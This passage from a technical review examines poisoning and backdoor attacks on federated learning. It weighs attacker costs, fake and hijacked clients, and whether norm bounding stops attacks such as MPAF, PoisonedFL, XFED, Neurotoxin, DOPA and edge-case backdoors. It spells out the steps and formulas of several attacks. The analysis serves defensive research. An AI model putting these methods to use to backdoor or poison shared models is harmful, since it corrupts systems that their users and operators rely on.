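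For a model with millions of clients, the review's figures seem to be the right order of magnitude. Controlling even 1% of the Spanish model's clients would take a million dollars' worth of phones, not counting the work of writing malicious code. For an app with 34,000 users, 1% would cost less than $10,000, and a small company could afford 10%. An attacker who spends $250,000 on 10,000 phones gets 0.001% of a billion clients, 0.24% of the Spanish model's clients, or about 23% of a federation that had 34,000 clients before the new phones joined. The finding that cheap defenses are enough therefore needs to be qualified by the number of clients in the federation.

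The $25 price also leaves out labour, which could be most of the cost of a small attack. But labour doesn't grow much with the number of phones, since code that works on one phone will usually work on thousands of the same model. An attacker who gets in through a popular app doesn't even have to pay the $25, because one malicious update could reach millions of phones that other people bought. The cost argument barely applies to such an attack, which depends more on skill and luck than on budget.

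AI systems that can find and exploit software flaws could make the labour cheaper, since much of it is breaking into devices, reading code that keeps changing and avoiding detection. They wouldn't make phones cheaper. They would also make fraud and ransomware cheaper, so a criminal would still have better uses for a botnet. Cheaper labour would matter most where labour is the main obstacle, as it would be against a small federation. These are inferences from the list of costs.

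An attacker may not need any hardware to poison the data. For the Spanish model, 0.1% of clients is 4,200 people, and an online campaign could conceivably persuade that many to type the same nonsense into their phones. They would struggle to lower the model's overall accuracy, but the campaign would cost its organiser almost nothing.

### Shares of phones and shares of updates

An attacker's influence on the average depends on the share of updates that are malicious, which may be larger than the attacker's share of phones. The server usually picks from phones that are charging, idle and on unmetered Wi-Fi. Most people use or carry their phones for most of the day, but an attacker can keep phones that meet all three conditions around the clock. If honest phones qualify 10% of the time and malicious ones always do, an attacker with 0.1% of all phones has about 1% of the phones available at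 any moment.

An operator can reduce this advantage by limiting how often each phone takes part, but hijacked phones could ignore a limit like Gboard's, which relied on a timer on the phone.

Random selection also hinders attackers in other ways, but many earlier tests ignored it by putting a fixed number of attackers in every round. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the server picks ten of 100 clients per round, an attacker would need to compromise at least 71 clients to have four or more of them picked in 99% of rounds.

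The number is correct if the server can pick the same client twice in one round. Federated learning normally doesn't allow that, in which case 69 compromised clients are enough. However, few attackers need four clients in almost every round. Under norm bounding, an attacker's combined effect depends on the average number of malicious updates per round, and 40 compromised clients would give an average of four. The calculation still shows a flaw in the tests, because an experiment that always places four attackers among ten participants is testing an attacker with 40% of the clients, whatever percentage the paper gives for the whole federation. If only ten of the 100 clients were malicious, four or more would appear together in about one round in 120.

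In the second calculation, Chen and colleagues put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row at 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, if the server picks 10% of clients each round. They call this "almost impossible". But 0.001% is the chance that the server picks one particular client all five times. An attacker with several clients only needs the server to pick one of them each round.

With ten of 100 clients compromised, the chance that a round of ten includes at least one attacker is

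$$1 - \frac{\binom{90}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.67$$

and the chance that this happens five times in a row is 0.67⁵, or about 13%. That is more than 13,000 times the published figure. The attacker can also wait, since training lasts for hundreds of rounds. The first run of five such rounds would be complete after about 20 rounds on average.

Attackers can also appear in consecutive rounds of a large federation. If 0.01% of clients are compromised and each round includes 6,500 clients, the number Gboard aimed for, the chance that five consecutive rounds all include an attacker is about 2.5%. Each of those rounds would typically include only one or two malicious updates among thousands, so norm bounding would leave them with very little effect. An attack that only needs to be present in consecutive rounds is therefore feasible even where one that needs a large share of each round is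 not.

Chen and colleagues agree with the 2022 review that hijacking phones in bulk is expensive and that most attack papers assume too many hijacked phones. But they call it practical for an attacker to control 1% to 10% of clients, which is 100 to 1,000 times the review's limit for model poisoning. Two papers can therefore mean different things when both describe their attackers as realistic.

### Attackers who make up their own clients

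An attacker who can create fake phones doesn't have to pay to hijack real ones. Cao and Gong (2022) made this argument in *MPAF*, replying to the review within months. They accept that compromising a large share of genuine clients is unaffordable, but point out that free software can emulate several Android phones at once on an ordinary computer, and that the attacker has complete control over each one from the start.

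Chen and colleagues note that complicated attacks take extra computing time, so a slow hijacked phone may miss the deadline for sending its update. A fake client on a fast computer is much less likely to miss it. But a fake client has no real user and therefore no real data, which many earlier attacks need to imitate honest updates.

Cao and Gong's attack uses only the shared model, which the server sends to every client it picks. Before training starts, the attacker chooses a bad model w′ with the same architecture, for example one with random parameters. In each round t, every fake client sends

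$$\Delta' = \lambda\,(w' - \theta_t)$$

where θ_t is the current shared model and λ is a large number, one million by default. Each update therefore points from the current model towards the bad one.

Cao and Gong simulated 1,000 genuine clients and usually added 100 fake ones, so fakes made up about 9% of the total. On the Purchase dataset, their attack lowered accuracy by 32 points when the server used trimmed mean, even though they gave the server the exact number of fake clients. With 250 fake clients, the drop was 49 points. Two simpler attacks, sending random noise and reversing the model's last change, lowered accuracy by at most 4 points with 100 fake clients. The results were similar whether the server sampled 1% of clients per round or all of them.

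Ten fake clients were enough to reduce the model to guessing under plain averaging, as expected, since a single enormous update can do it. Cao and Gong also argue that random sampling does not protect plain averaging when compromised clients are rare. Even if honest clients could repair the damage over time, the server might pick an attacker too close to the end of training for them to do so.

Norm bounding limits the length of each update, so an attacker no longer benefits from multiplying updates by a million. Cao and Gong tested it together with trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, again with 100 fake clients. Accuracy was 85% with no attack and no limit, and 68% under attack with the best limit they found. Tighter limits weakened the attack but slowed honest training so much that accuracy was lower. They left out the results for norm bounding with plain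 averaging, which is the combination an operator with a cheap defense would use. They wrote that plain averaging was always close to random guessing under their attack, but it is unclear whether they meant with norm bounding or without it.

Once updates are clipped, an attacker's influence depends heavily on the share of clients that are fake. For example, suppose a model has one parameter, and the best value for honest clients' data is 3. Each honest client sends an update equal to half the distance from the current value to 3, each fake client sends −1, and updates are clipped to a length of at most 1. With ten honest clients and one fake, the model stops moving at 2.8, where the honest updates add up to +1 and cancel the fake one. With 1,000 honest clients and one fake, it stops at 2.998. More rounds don't help the attacker, because the honest updates grow as the model moves away from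 3.

A neural network is less well protected than this example suggests. Its parameters can move a long way in many directions before honest clients' errors increase much, so an attacker's steady push can build up over hundreds of rounds before honest clients' updates counteract it.

PoisonedFL, the attack from *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, tries to exploit this. The paper first measures how often the parameters in existing attacks' malicious updates change sign from one round to the next. In a test on digits with trimmed mean, more than 35% changed sign in Cao and Gong's attack, and more than 40% did in the attack by Fang and colleagues during roughly the last 1,500 rounds. Completely random signs would give 50%. The malicious updates from different rounds therefore cancelled out much of each other's effect.

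In PoisonedFL, the attacker randomly chooses before training whether to push each parameter up or down, and every fake client pushes it that way throughout training. A random direction is enough because a model that moves far enough in almost any direction stops working.

The attacker still has to choose how hard to push without knowing which defense the server uses. PoisonedFL does this in three steps:

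1. Look at how the shared model changed in the last round and subtract an estimate of the fake clients' contribution. The remainder shows roughly how large honest changes are for each parameter, and the fake updates copy those proportions.
2. Multiply the result by the length of the last change to the model and by a factor c, which starts at 8.
3. Look back over 50 rounds and count how many parameters moved in the chosen direction. If the count is no higher than luck would explain, assume that the defense is rejecting the updates and multiply c by 0.7, but never let it fall below 0.5.

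The third step is a very sensitive test. In a model with a million parameters, about 500,000 would move in the chosen direction by chance, and the probability of more than about 501,200 doing so is less than 1%. The attacker can therefore detect its influence even when it has barely changed the model. Filtering or clipping updates doesn't stop the attacker from seeing the result, because the server sends out the new model every round.

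The main experiments used 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, with 10% of them taking part in each round. Across five datasets and nine aggregation rules, including norm bounding, the attack raised the error rate by at least 15.8 points. In 29 of the 45 combinations, the model did little or no better than random guessing. The designers also tried to detect fake clients by looking for updates whose signs never change, but the attack remained almost as effective when the fake clients flipped a small random fraction of the signs in their updates each round.

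These are serious results for a federation that lets anyone join, although the attacker controlled about 17% of clients, far above the 1% at which norm bounding worked. Cao and Gong describe fake clients as easy and cheap to create but don't put a price on them. To match the 100 fakes per 1,000 genuine clients in their tests, an attacker on Gboard's Spanish model would need 420,000 fake phones. If each computer could run 20 of them, that would take 21,000 computers. Fake phones can always be available, so about 2,100 computers could be enough if honest phones qualify only 10% of the time. The review's limit for model poisoning, 0.01% of clients, is 420 fake phones on the Spanish model, which 21 computers could run. Emulation therefore makes that limit easy to exceed, but the shares in these attack papers would still require a large operation.

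### Infected phones that work alone

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) return to hijacked phones in *XFED*. They doubt that fake clients will get past an operator that checks who is joining. They also accept that a conventional botnet is hard to maintain, because its phones have to exchange data and take instructions from a central server, which firewalls can detect and defenders can shut down. So they designed an attack in which the phones never communicate with one another or with the attacker.

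Each infected phone first trains honestly on its own data to get a result φ, and then sends

$$\varphi' = \varphi - \mu\,\frac{\varphi}{\lVert \varphi \rVert}$$

which moves the result backwards by a distance μ. To choose μ, the phone looks at how much the shared model changed in each of the last eight rounds. It takes the median change for each parameter, adds four times the typical deviation from that median, and uses the length of the resulting vector. This should be about as far as an update can stray without looking like an outlier. Because all the phones start from the same shared model and follow the same rule, they can push in similar directions without coordinating.

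With 20% of clients compromised, the stronger version of XFED did more damage than earlier attacks in most of the tests. Mouri and colleagues didn't test norm bounding by itself. The closest defense they tried clips the updates, sorts them into two clusters and averages the larger one. Against this defense, XFED reduced accuracy by 20 to 80 points, depending on the dataset and the type of federation. The clustering step can discard honest updates, so it is hard to say how much accuracy the model would have lost with norm bounding alone.

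The same defense held up much better against fake clients. When 20% of clients were fake, Cao and Gong's attack and PoisonedFL each lowered its accuracy by only 3 to 12 points. Mouri and colleagues report that PoisonedFL is very sensitive to its settings and works less well when all clients take part in every round. But it still lowered trimmed mean's accuracy on Purchase by 62 points in a simulated federation of 10,000 clients that sampled 1% of them per round.

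The XFED experiments varied the share of malicious clients from 1% to 30%, and the paper emphasises the damage at 5% and above. In the federation of 10,000 clients, XFED caused a loss of 22 points at 5% and about 73 points at 20% against SignGuard, a defense that looks for unusual patterns of positive and negative values. At these shares, the results are a warning about defenses that try to recognise malicious updates, but they don't show what happens at 0.1%.

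| Attack | Malicious clients | Share of all clients | Number needed against the Spanish Gboard model | Accuracy lost when the server clips updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review's model poisoning | Compromised | 0.01% | 420 | Under 1 point |
| MPAF | Fake | 9% | 420,000 | 17 points, with trimmed mean |
| PoisonedFL | Fake | 17% | 840,000 | At least 15.8 points |
| XFED | Compromised | 20% | 840,000 | 20 to 80 points, with clustering |

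Mouri and colleagues argue that malware could plausibly infect enough phones, citing Triada and Joker, two families of Android malware, as evidence that malicious code can spread quietly. Their attack on Gboard is hypothetical, though, and avoids only some of the costs in the 2022 review. The malware would still have to get onto the phones, evade antimalware software, detect when federated training starts and alter the update before the phone sends it. The attacker would also have to update the malware every time the app changed, which is harder if the phones never contact the attacker.

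### Whether a phone can prove that it is genuine

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator has already kept fake clients out. They write that an operator who faces millions of fake accounts should improve its checks on devices before it deploys federated learning. This is reasonable advice, but it means their percentages describe only operators whose checks work. The review cites a 2019 news report that Facebook had closed 5.4 billion fake accounts in one year, which shows how many fakes people will create when accounts are easy to open.

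The main technical check is device attestation. A chip in the phone holds a secret key that the phone's owner can't read. When an app requests attestation, the phone uses this key to sign a statement about the device and its software, and the operator's server checks the signature. An emulator has no such key, so a server that requires a hardware signature should be able to reject it. Google's attestation service is Play Integrity, which replaced SafetyNet, and Apple offers App Attest for iPhones.

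Attestation should also make model poisoning harder, because a rooted phone or one with altered system software is supposed to fail the check. If attestation works, it makes norm bounding more useful under secure aggregation, where phones clip their own updates. A phone that can prove it is running the operator's software gives the server some reason to believe it clipped its update, without the heavy computation of a zero-knowledge proof.

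But attackers can target whichever accepted device has the weakest attestation. A flaw that lets a modified phone pass as genuine may work on every phone of that model. An attacker who extracts a key from one phone could try to use it for many emulated ones until the operator notices and blocks it. Strict checks also shut out honest people whose phones are old or run alternative software, so the federated model learns less from them.

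Attestation can't detect bad data on a genuine phone, so an attacker who buys many cheap phones and leaves their software alone will pass every check. This attacker can only poison data, and the operator's software will still clip the updates and cap the number of examples. Controlling 0.1% of the clients for the Spanish Gboard model would take 4,200 phones and cost $105,000. In the review's tests, norm bounding kept the loss below a point when attackers controlled that share. In a federation of 34,000 clients, the same money would buy enough phones to control more than 10%.

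## Whether cheap defenses stop backdoors

The 2022 review did not test backdoors, so its finding that norm bounding keeps accuracy losses below one percentage point does not cover them. The evidence on backdoors so far is discouraging. In the FLPoison benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that targeted attacks on MNIST were almost as successful against norm clipping as against plain averaging. But attackers made up at least 20% of clients in those tests, and every client took part in every round. Cheap defenses might do much better against a few attackers who participate only occasionally.

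### Why a backdoor can need so little

Suppose a model with two parameters sorts pictures into planes and trucks using the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where a positive score means a plane. Ordinary planes have the features (1, 0) and ordinary trucks have (−1, 0). A rare plane with unusual paintwork has the features (0.3, 1). Training has reached w = (1, 0.2), so the rare plane scores 0.5 and the model classifies it correctly.

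To make the model label ordinary planes as trucks, an attacker has to push w₁ from 1 to below 0. This ruins the model's accuracy, and every honest client with a plane or a truck pushes w₁ back. To make the model label only the rare plane as a truck, the attacker has to push w₂ from 0.2 to below −0.3. Ordinary pictures have a zero in the second position, so changing w₂ doesn't affect their scores, and honest training never moves w₂.

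Norm bounding slows the second attacker but doesn't stop it. With 50 clients of equal weight and a limit of 1, each malicious update moves w₂ by at most 0.02, so the attacker needs 26 of them. That takes about 520 rounds on average if 0.1% of clients are malicious, and about 5,200 rounds if 0.01% are. If some honest clients had correctly labelled pictures of the rare plane, their updates would move w₂ in the opposite direction, and the attacker might never succeed.

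In a real network, most parameters affect many inputs, so an attacker seldom meets so little resistance. But the example includes the two factors researchers have argued about since 2018, which are how far the attacker has to move the model and how strongly honest clients resist.

### Replacing the model in one round

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues introduced model replacement in *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). The attacker trains a backdoored model θ\* and then sends an update so large that the server's average lands on it. In the form that Sun and colleagues give, the malicious update is

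$$\Delta' = \beta\,(\theta^* - \theta_t), \qquad \beta = \frac{d}{\eta\, d_1}$$

where θ_t is the current model, d is the number of examples in the round, d₁ is the attacker's number and η is the server's step size. With 30 equal clients and η = 1, β is 30. The server divides the update by 30, so the new model is θ\* plus a thirtieth of the honest updates' sum. Late in training, honest updates are small and the result is very close to θ\*.

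The attacker needs to know β, which the designers suggested finding by trial and error, according to Zhang and colleagues. The designers also added a term to the training objective that penalises θ\* for being unusual, such as pointing in a different direction from the current model.

Norm bounding defeats this attack because it undoes the scaling. If the server averages updates from 30 clients and θ\* is at a distance of 3 from the current model, the scaled update has a length of 90. A norm limit of 3 shrinks that length to 3, so after averaging, the update moves the model by only 0.1, a thirtieth of the way to θ\*.

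Lycklama and colleagues confirmed this in experiments where one client attacked once, in the fifth round, when the model was already accurate. The client multiplied its update by 30 on a digit task and by 100 on CIFAR-10, and planted the backdoor both times. Limits of 4.0 on the digit task and 5.0 on CIFAR-10 stopped the attack, even when the attacker knew the limit and used any of three methods designed to work within it.

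### Clipping and noise on handwritten digits

Sun and colleagues were the first of these researchers to argue that simple defenses might be enough. In each round of their handwriting task, 30 of the 3,383 people took part. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s, and in the main tests the targets were 30 people with about 300 images in total. Earlier researchers had assumed that honest clients held no examples of the attacker's targets. Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold some, correctly labelled, so honest training could work against the backdoor.

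In the experiments, one attacker took part in every round when 3.3% of clients (about 112 people) were malicious, and in every tenth round when 0.33% (about 11 people) were. Attackers on this fixed schedule did slightly better than attackers the server picked at random.

The attackers also adapted to the limit by training the backdoored model in stages and pulling it back towards the shared model after each stage, so that the update would just fit within the limit after scaling. This method is called projected gradient descent.

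| Defense | Malicious clients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% and 0.33% | Much weaker attack at the lower share |
| Limit of 10 | 3.3% and 0.33% | Much weaker attack at the lower share |
| Limit of 5 | 3.3% | Attack still worked |
| Limit of 5, plus weak noise | 3.3% | Attack weakened, with little loss of accuracy |
| Limit of 3 | 3.3% | Attack mitigated, with almost no loss of accuracy |

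Sun and colleagues concluded that a backdoor attacker needs many malicious clients, and that success declines once their share falls below 1%. They plotted the success rates as curves but did not give the numbers in the text.

When the length of updates was limited to 10, the attack became harder as the number of targeted people rose from 10 to 50, partly because the model had more exceptions to learn and partly because honest clients held more correct examples that counteracted them. Sun and colleagues also warned that an attacker might do better by directly designing the most harmful update of the permitted length or by planning across several rounds, and later researchers did both.

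### Rare inputs

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, replied that the attacker should target inputs that honest clients rarely have. They define an edge-case set as one in which every input x has probability P(x) ≤ p, for some small p above zero. They exclude p = 0 because inputs that never occur are easier to detect.

"Attack of the Tails" (Wang et al., 2020) describes backdoors that make models fail on rare inputs. In its examples, a CIFAR-10 model labels Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and a digit model classifies an unusual style of handwritten 7 as a 1. One text model classifies positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative, and another completes sentences about Athens with unpleasant words. Most users would never see these mistakes, and those who did might all belong to one group. Errors that affect so few people barely change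 average accuracy, so an operator would have trouble noticing them.

Wang and colleagues tested three ways to plant such a backdoor:

1. Mix edge-case examples with ordinary ones in the client's data and let the client's software train as usual.
2. Take over the software and use projected gradient descent to keep the update within the server's limit.
3. Do the same but also scale the update up to the limit.

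The first method needs only data poisoning. The resulting update comes from ordinary training, so its norm may be no larger than an honest update's, in which case norm bounding doesn't shrink it. A cap on each client's data limits the attacker's weight, but the attacker can still poison every example the cap allows.

Wang and colleagues report that their attacks worked on image, digit and text tasks when 0.5% to 1% of users were malicious, and that the attacks survived norm clipping, weak noise, Krum and Multi-Krum. These shares are lower than those in most attack papers, but they are 5 to 10 times the review's limit for data poisoning and 50 to 100 times its limit for model poisoning.

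Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why limiting the length of updates can't rule out backdoors. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a trained model get it wrong. They prove that, under mild conditions, a model with this weakness can also be given a backdoor by changing its parameters by at most a constant times the size of the change in the input.

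A single layer of a network illustrates the idea. The layer turns an input x into Wx, where W is its matrix of parameters. Suppose that adding a small ε to x fools the model. The attacker can get the same output for the original x by changing the matrix instead:

$$\Delta W = \frac{W\varepsilon\, x^{\top}}{\lVert x \rVert^2}, \qquad (W + \Delta W)\,x = W(x + \varepsilon)$$

The length of this change is ‖Wε‖/‖x‖, which is small when ε is small. The change doesn't affect the output for any input at right angles to x. The theorem doesn't show whether any particular limit is low enough to be useful, because its constant depends on the network and the data.

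The 2022 review assumed that an operator could find backdoors by examining the model's neurons. Wang and colleagues dispute this. They prove that detecting a backdoor is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case, and that gradient-based methods are unlikely to find edge-case backdoors. The proof weakens the review's reason for setting backdoors aside, but inspection may still be useful, because a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy for the models people actually train.

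### Making a backdoor last

Honest training tends to erase a backdoor once the attacker stops sending malicious updates. This makes norm bounding more effective, because it limits how much of the backdoor an attacker can plant at a time, and honest training may erase that part before the attacker next participates.

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, tried to slow the erasure. In most rounds, a small number of parameters account for most of the length of the honest clients' combined gradient. The Neurotoxin attacker finds the parameters that moved least in the shared model's last update and restricts the malicious update to those. In the plane example, the attacker would change w₂ and leave w₁ alone. Zhang and colleagues call the method a one-line modification of existing attacks and report that, across ten language and image tasks, it could double the time a backdoor lasted.

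How much this helps depends on how often the attacker appears. Suppose honest training erases 10% of the backdoor every round, and each malicious update adds one unit to it. The table shows the largest backdoor the attacker can build up, and how that changes if the backdoor lasts twice as long.

| Malicious update | Normal backdoor | Backdoor that lasts twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 10 units | 19.5 units |
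| Every 10 rounds | 1.5 units | 2.4 units |
| Every 100 rounds | 1.0 unit | 1.0 unit |

Doubling a backdoor's durability therefore does little for an attacker who rarely takes part. It could matter more in a federation the size of Gboard, where rounds are so large that about half of them would include a malicious update even if the attacker controlled only 0.01% of clients. Averaging would make each of those updates tiny, but they could add up if little of their effect was erased between rounds.

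### Common and rare targets

Sun and colleagues found that clipping worked against backdoors, while Wang and colleagues found that it didn't. Lycklama and colleagues argue that both were right, because the two teams attacked different kinds of input. A backdoor can target common inputs or one of the many small groups of unusual examples in a large dataset, such as cars photographed from odd angles.

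In the tests on common targets, the attacker tried to make a digit model read 7s as 1s and a CIFAR-10 model label green cars as birds. One malicious client took part in every round, alongside 29 honest clients on the digit task and 39 on CIFAR-10. With no limit, the attack's success rate stayed above 95% on digits and above 80% on CIFAR-10. A limit of 1.0 on digits and 5.0 on CIFAR-10 prevented the backdoor and hardly affected ordinary accuracy.

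These results are more convincing than those from 2019 because the attacker used a stronger method, Anticipate. It simulates several future rounds of honest training and chooses the update that will have the desired effect after them. Sun and colleagues had warned about this kind of planning across rounds. On digits, stopping the attack required a limit of 1.0, whereas 3 had been enough in the 2019 tests, although the two sets of experiments also differ in other ways.

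An operator wouldn't have to guess these values. Lycklama and colleagues set limits from the median update length, and those limits stayed below these values on both tasks.

Lycklama and colleagues tested norm bounds on the rare targets that Wang and colleagues had used, Southwest planes and European-style 7s, and concluded that the bounds were of limited use. They explain that a good model has to memorise rare examples. If only one client in a thousand writes a 7 with a bar through it, the model has to learn this style from very few updates. An attacker can use the same ability to teach it that a barred 7 is a 1. A server that prevented a handful of clients from teaching the model anything new would also prevent it from learning unusual handwriting.

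More elaborate rules have the same problem. Wang and colleagues warn that filtering out suspicious updates also filters out honest clients with diverse data, and that a carefully tuned attack can even benefit from Krum. Krum did sharply reduce the success of targeted attacks in FLPoison, so it may be worth using against some backdoors, but using it sacrifices a lot of accuracy and much of what unusual clients could contribute.

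### One malicious client among a hundred

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DOPA*, claim that a single client can plant a backdoor through almost any defense. They simulated 100 clients, one of them malicious, and the server picked ten at random each round. The attack lasted 50 rounds, so the server would pick the malicious client five times on average. Training began from an already accurate model.

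Most of the attacker's effort goes into the trigger, which is a patch of 5 × 5 pixels in the corner of the image. DOPA designs it in three steps:

1. Make three copies of the shared model and train each on different local data at a different speed, to imitate the variety among honest clients.
2. Adjust the patch so that all three copies misclassify images containing it, taking larger steps when the copies agree on how to change it.
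3. Train the client's model on images with the patch and send the resulting update.

If a patch already pushes the model towards the wrong answer, the malicious update doesn't have to change the model as much. The next table compares DOPA on CIFAR-10 with Neurotoxin and A3FL, an earlier attack that also optimises its trigger. Each figure is the average success rate over the ten rounds after the attack ended.

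| Attack | Malicious clients | No defense | Limit of 1.0 | Limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 1 of 100 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Neurotoxin | 10 of 100 | 63.5% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| A3FL | 1 of 100 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 23.7% |
| A3FL | 5 of 100 | 100% | 100% | 79.4% |
| DOPA | 1 of 100 | 100% | 100% | 90.6% |

Norm bounding almost completely stopped Neurotoxin, even when 10% of clients were malicious, although Qin and colleagues note that Neurotoxin needs a longer attack to work well. Against DOPA, norm bounding did nothing at a limit of 1.0 and little at 0.1. Adding weak noise at the 1.0 limit didn't help either. DOPA still succeeded 100% of the time, and average accuracy during the attack was 3.5 points lower than with the same defense and no attack.

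Tightening the limit further is unattractive. Lycklama and colleagues found that a limit of 1.0 already slowed training on CIFAR-10, though with a different network. DOPA beat a limit of 0.1. That test started from an already trained model, so it didn't show how well a new model would train under that limit.

If all clients have equal weight, five malicious updates in rounds of ten clients can move the model by a total of at most half the limit on a single update, or 0.05 when the limit is 0.1. An attacker with 0.1% of clients would reach the same fraction of the limit in 500 rounds, and one with 0.01% would reach it in 5,000. Both are within the 500 to 10,000 rounds typical for phones. However, the phone attacker's influence would be spread over a much longer time, giving honest clients more opportunity to erase it.

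DOPA's headline success rates overstate the effect of its backdoor. Qin and colleagues applied a DOPA patch to a clean CIFAR-10 model, and it succeeded 50.4% of the time. No aggregation rule can prevent the patch from fooling a clean model. In some runs, Krum rejected every malicious update, yet the success rate still reached 40% to 50%. Krum therefore probably blocked the poisoning completely in the test with a 43% success rate. The 91% success rate against a limit of 0.1 suggests that poisoning contributed about 40 points.

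The results on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of images, are better evidence against norm bounding. The patch had almost no effect by itself, as its success rate was 0.9% under Krum. Under norm bounding, the rate was 90%. Strangely, it was only 78% with no defense. All the experiments used the same random seed, so we can't tell from them how much the results depend on luck. Chance affects how often the server picks the malicious client, which would be at most twice in 50 rounds in about one run in nine.

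DOPA also needs someone to add the patch to the input when the model is in use. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that such triggers are unlikely to appear naturally. The attack threatens a system that checks photographs from strangers, but is much less of a threat to a keyboard, where the victim does the typing. Edge-case backdoors don't require anyone to add a trigger, because their triggers already occur naturally.

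### Random participation and uneven devices

Some successful attacks depend on malicious clients taking part far more often than they would under random selection. *Venomancer* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports a backdoor with an almost invisible trigger that survives norm clipping and weak noise, and emphasises that the attack needs only 2% of clients. But those two clients, out of 100, take part in every ten-client round, so they supply 20% of the updates. If the server chose the ten clients at random, both would appear in fewer than one round in 100.

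Chen and colleagues tested backdoors without this advantage. They simulated 100 clients, picked ten at random each round, and made between 1% and 10% of all clients malicious. Clients had different mixtures of data, slower devices did less training, and devices with poor connections sometimes failed to deliver their updates. They compared this with an idealised federation whose clients had similar data and reliable, equally fast devices.

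Since the success rate can jump from one round to the next, Chen and colleagues measure it over the last tenth of training, which is 200 rounds for images and 50 for text and tables. If a_t is the success rate in round t and R is the number of these rounds, their two measures are

$$\text{BSA} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_t a_t, \qquad \text{BSV} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_t (a_t - \text{BSA})^2}$$

BSA is the attack's average success rate across rounds, which shows whether it keeps working. BSV measures how much that rate fluctuates. It is called a variance, but the square root makes it a standard deviation. A backdoor that works perfectly in every other round and fails completely in between has a BSA of 50% and a BSV of 50 points, while its final-round success is either 100% or zero. The average and fluctuation of ordinary accuracy are calculated the same way, to detect attacks that visibly damage the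 model.

The image experiments used six attacks: model replacement, edge-case backdoors, Neurotoxin, A3FL, DBA and CerP. In DBA and CerP, several malicious clients cooperate. DBA divides one trigger into pieces and gives each malicious client a different piece. The experiments on text and tabular data used the same attacks except A3FL and CerP.

| Data | Task | What held up under practical conditions |
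|---|---|---|
| Images | CIFAR-10 | Several attacks kept a high average success rate, but some fluctuated widely |
| Text | Film reviews and news topics | Several attacks kept a high success rate, and the stronger ones did little harm to accuracy |
| Tables | Hospital records (Texas100) | Edge-case backdoors stayed effective; DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin were much weaker |
| Tables | Shopping records (Purchase100) | DBA did well at one share of attackers but wrecked ordinary accuracy; model replacement mostly failed |

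Many of the same attacks had looked almost perfect under idealised conditions. Success also didn't rise steadily with the number of malicious clients. Chen and colleagues conclude that adding more of them doesn't guarantee a better attack, though chance may explain some of this, since the attackers appear at varying times.

The weak results for model replacement call for caution because Chen and colleagues may have tested the attack without scaling. They describe scaling as the way this attack works, but they exclude it from their practical setting because it damages ordinary accuracy, and they don't specify the scaling factors.

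Chen and colleagues used plain averaging with no defense against poisoning and left their results for untargeted attacks out of the paper, so their experiments measure how dangerous backdoors are but can't show whether norm bounding stops the ones that remain. Still, edge-case backdoors survived on hospital records, which is a bad sign for norm bounding because Lycklama and colleagues found that it handled these attacks poorly.

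### Which backdoors get through

Norm bounding stops an attacker who tries to replace the model with one very large update, whatever share of clients the attacker controls. If the limit is close to the length of honest updates, it can also stop backdoors on common inputs, of which honest clients have many correct examples. It slows attackers who build up a backdoor over many rounds, but they may still succeed, depending on how often they take part and how quickly honest training repairs the damage. Backdoors that use rare natural inputs or optimised triggers can get past it, even when the attacker controls only one client in a hundred.

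All of this evidence comes from tests with larger attacker shares than the 2022 review describes as realistic. The table lists the tests with both a stated attacker share and a stated limit.

| Test | Malicious share | Participation | Limit | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, digits | 0.33% of clients | One attacker every ten rounds | 10 | Much weaker than at 3.3% |
| Sun and colleagues, digits | 3.3% of clients | One attacker every round | 3 | Mitigated |
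| Lycklama and colleagues, green cars | 2.5% of each round | One attacker every round | 5.0 | Prevented |
| Qin and colleagues, pixel patch | 1% of clients | Random, about five times in 50 rounds | 0.1 | 91% success |

The lowest share of compromised clients here, 0.33%, is about three times the review's limit for data poisoning and 33 times its limit for model poisoning. Sun and colleagues tested that share only with a loose limit on update size and a target that honest clients could defend. The missing experiment would give 0.1% of clients an edge-case backdoor or a DOPA trigger, have the server select clients at random for several thousand rounds, and set the size limit from the median honest update. It should also test the trigger on a clean model to separate the effect of poisoning from errors the trigger causes by itself.

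## Small federations and the fine-tuning of language models

Cheap defenses work in federations of phones largely because an attacker controls very few of the phones and the server seldom picks those few for a training round. A federation of ten hospitals has neither advantage, since one malicious hospital is 10% of the clients and takes part in every round. Even with norm bounding, that hospital keeps a tenth of the weight in the average, or more if the server weights members by their number of records and it has more than most.

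If an attacker controls one of ten hospitals and each update is limited to τ, that hospital can push the model by up to 10τ over 100 rounds. In the 2022 review's handwriting test, an attacker with 0.01% of clients could push the model by about 0.05τ over 500 rounds. Attacks in the review's tests began to get past norm bounding when the attacker controlled one client in ten, the same share as in the hospital example.

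Even so, Shejwalkar and colleagues worry less about poisoning in federations of organisations than in federations of phones. They argue that nobody is likely to poison a cross-silo federation by sending malicious updates, and they report that corrupted data had a negligible effect on one such federation.

### The test with 50 organisations

They simulated 50 organisations that all took part in every round, each with data from the same number of users, such as patients or bank customers. A small percentage of the users were malicious, and each supplied 100 times as much data as an average user, with flipped labels. The organisations trained on everything they received. In one version the malicious users were spread evenly, and in the other they were concentrated in a few organisations. Accuracy barely changed in either version, even with plain averaging.

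Suppose each of the 50 organisations is a hospital with 1,000 patients, and 50 of the 50,000 patients are malicious. If every hospital has one malicious patient, about 9% of each hospital's records are poisoned. If all 50 are in the same hospital, 84% of its records are poisoned and the other 49 hospitals have none. That hospital gets 2% of the weight if all hospitals count equally, and 11% if the server weights them by records. Limiting each hospital's weight is therefore a useful precaution even when the hospital is honest.

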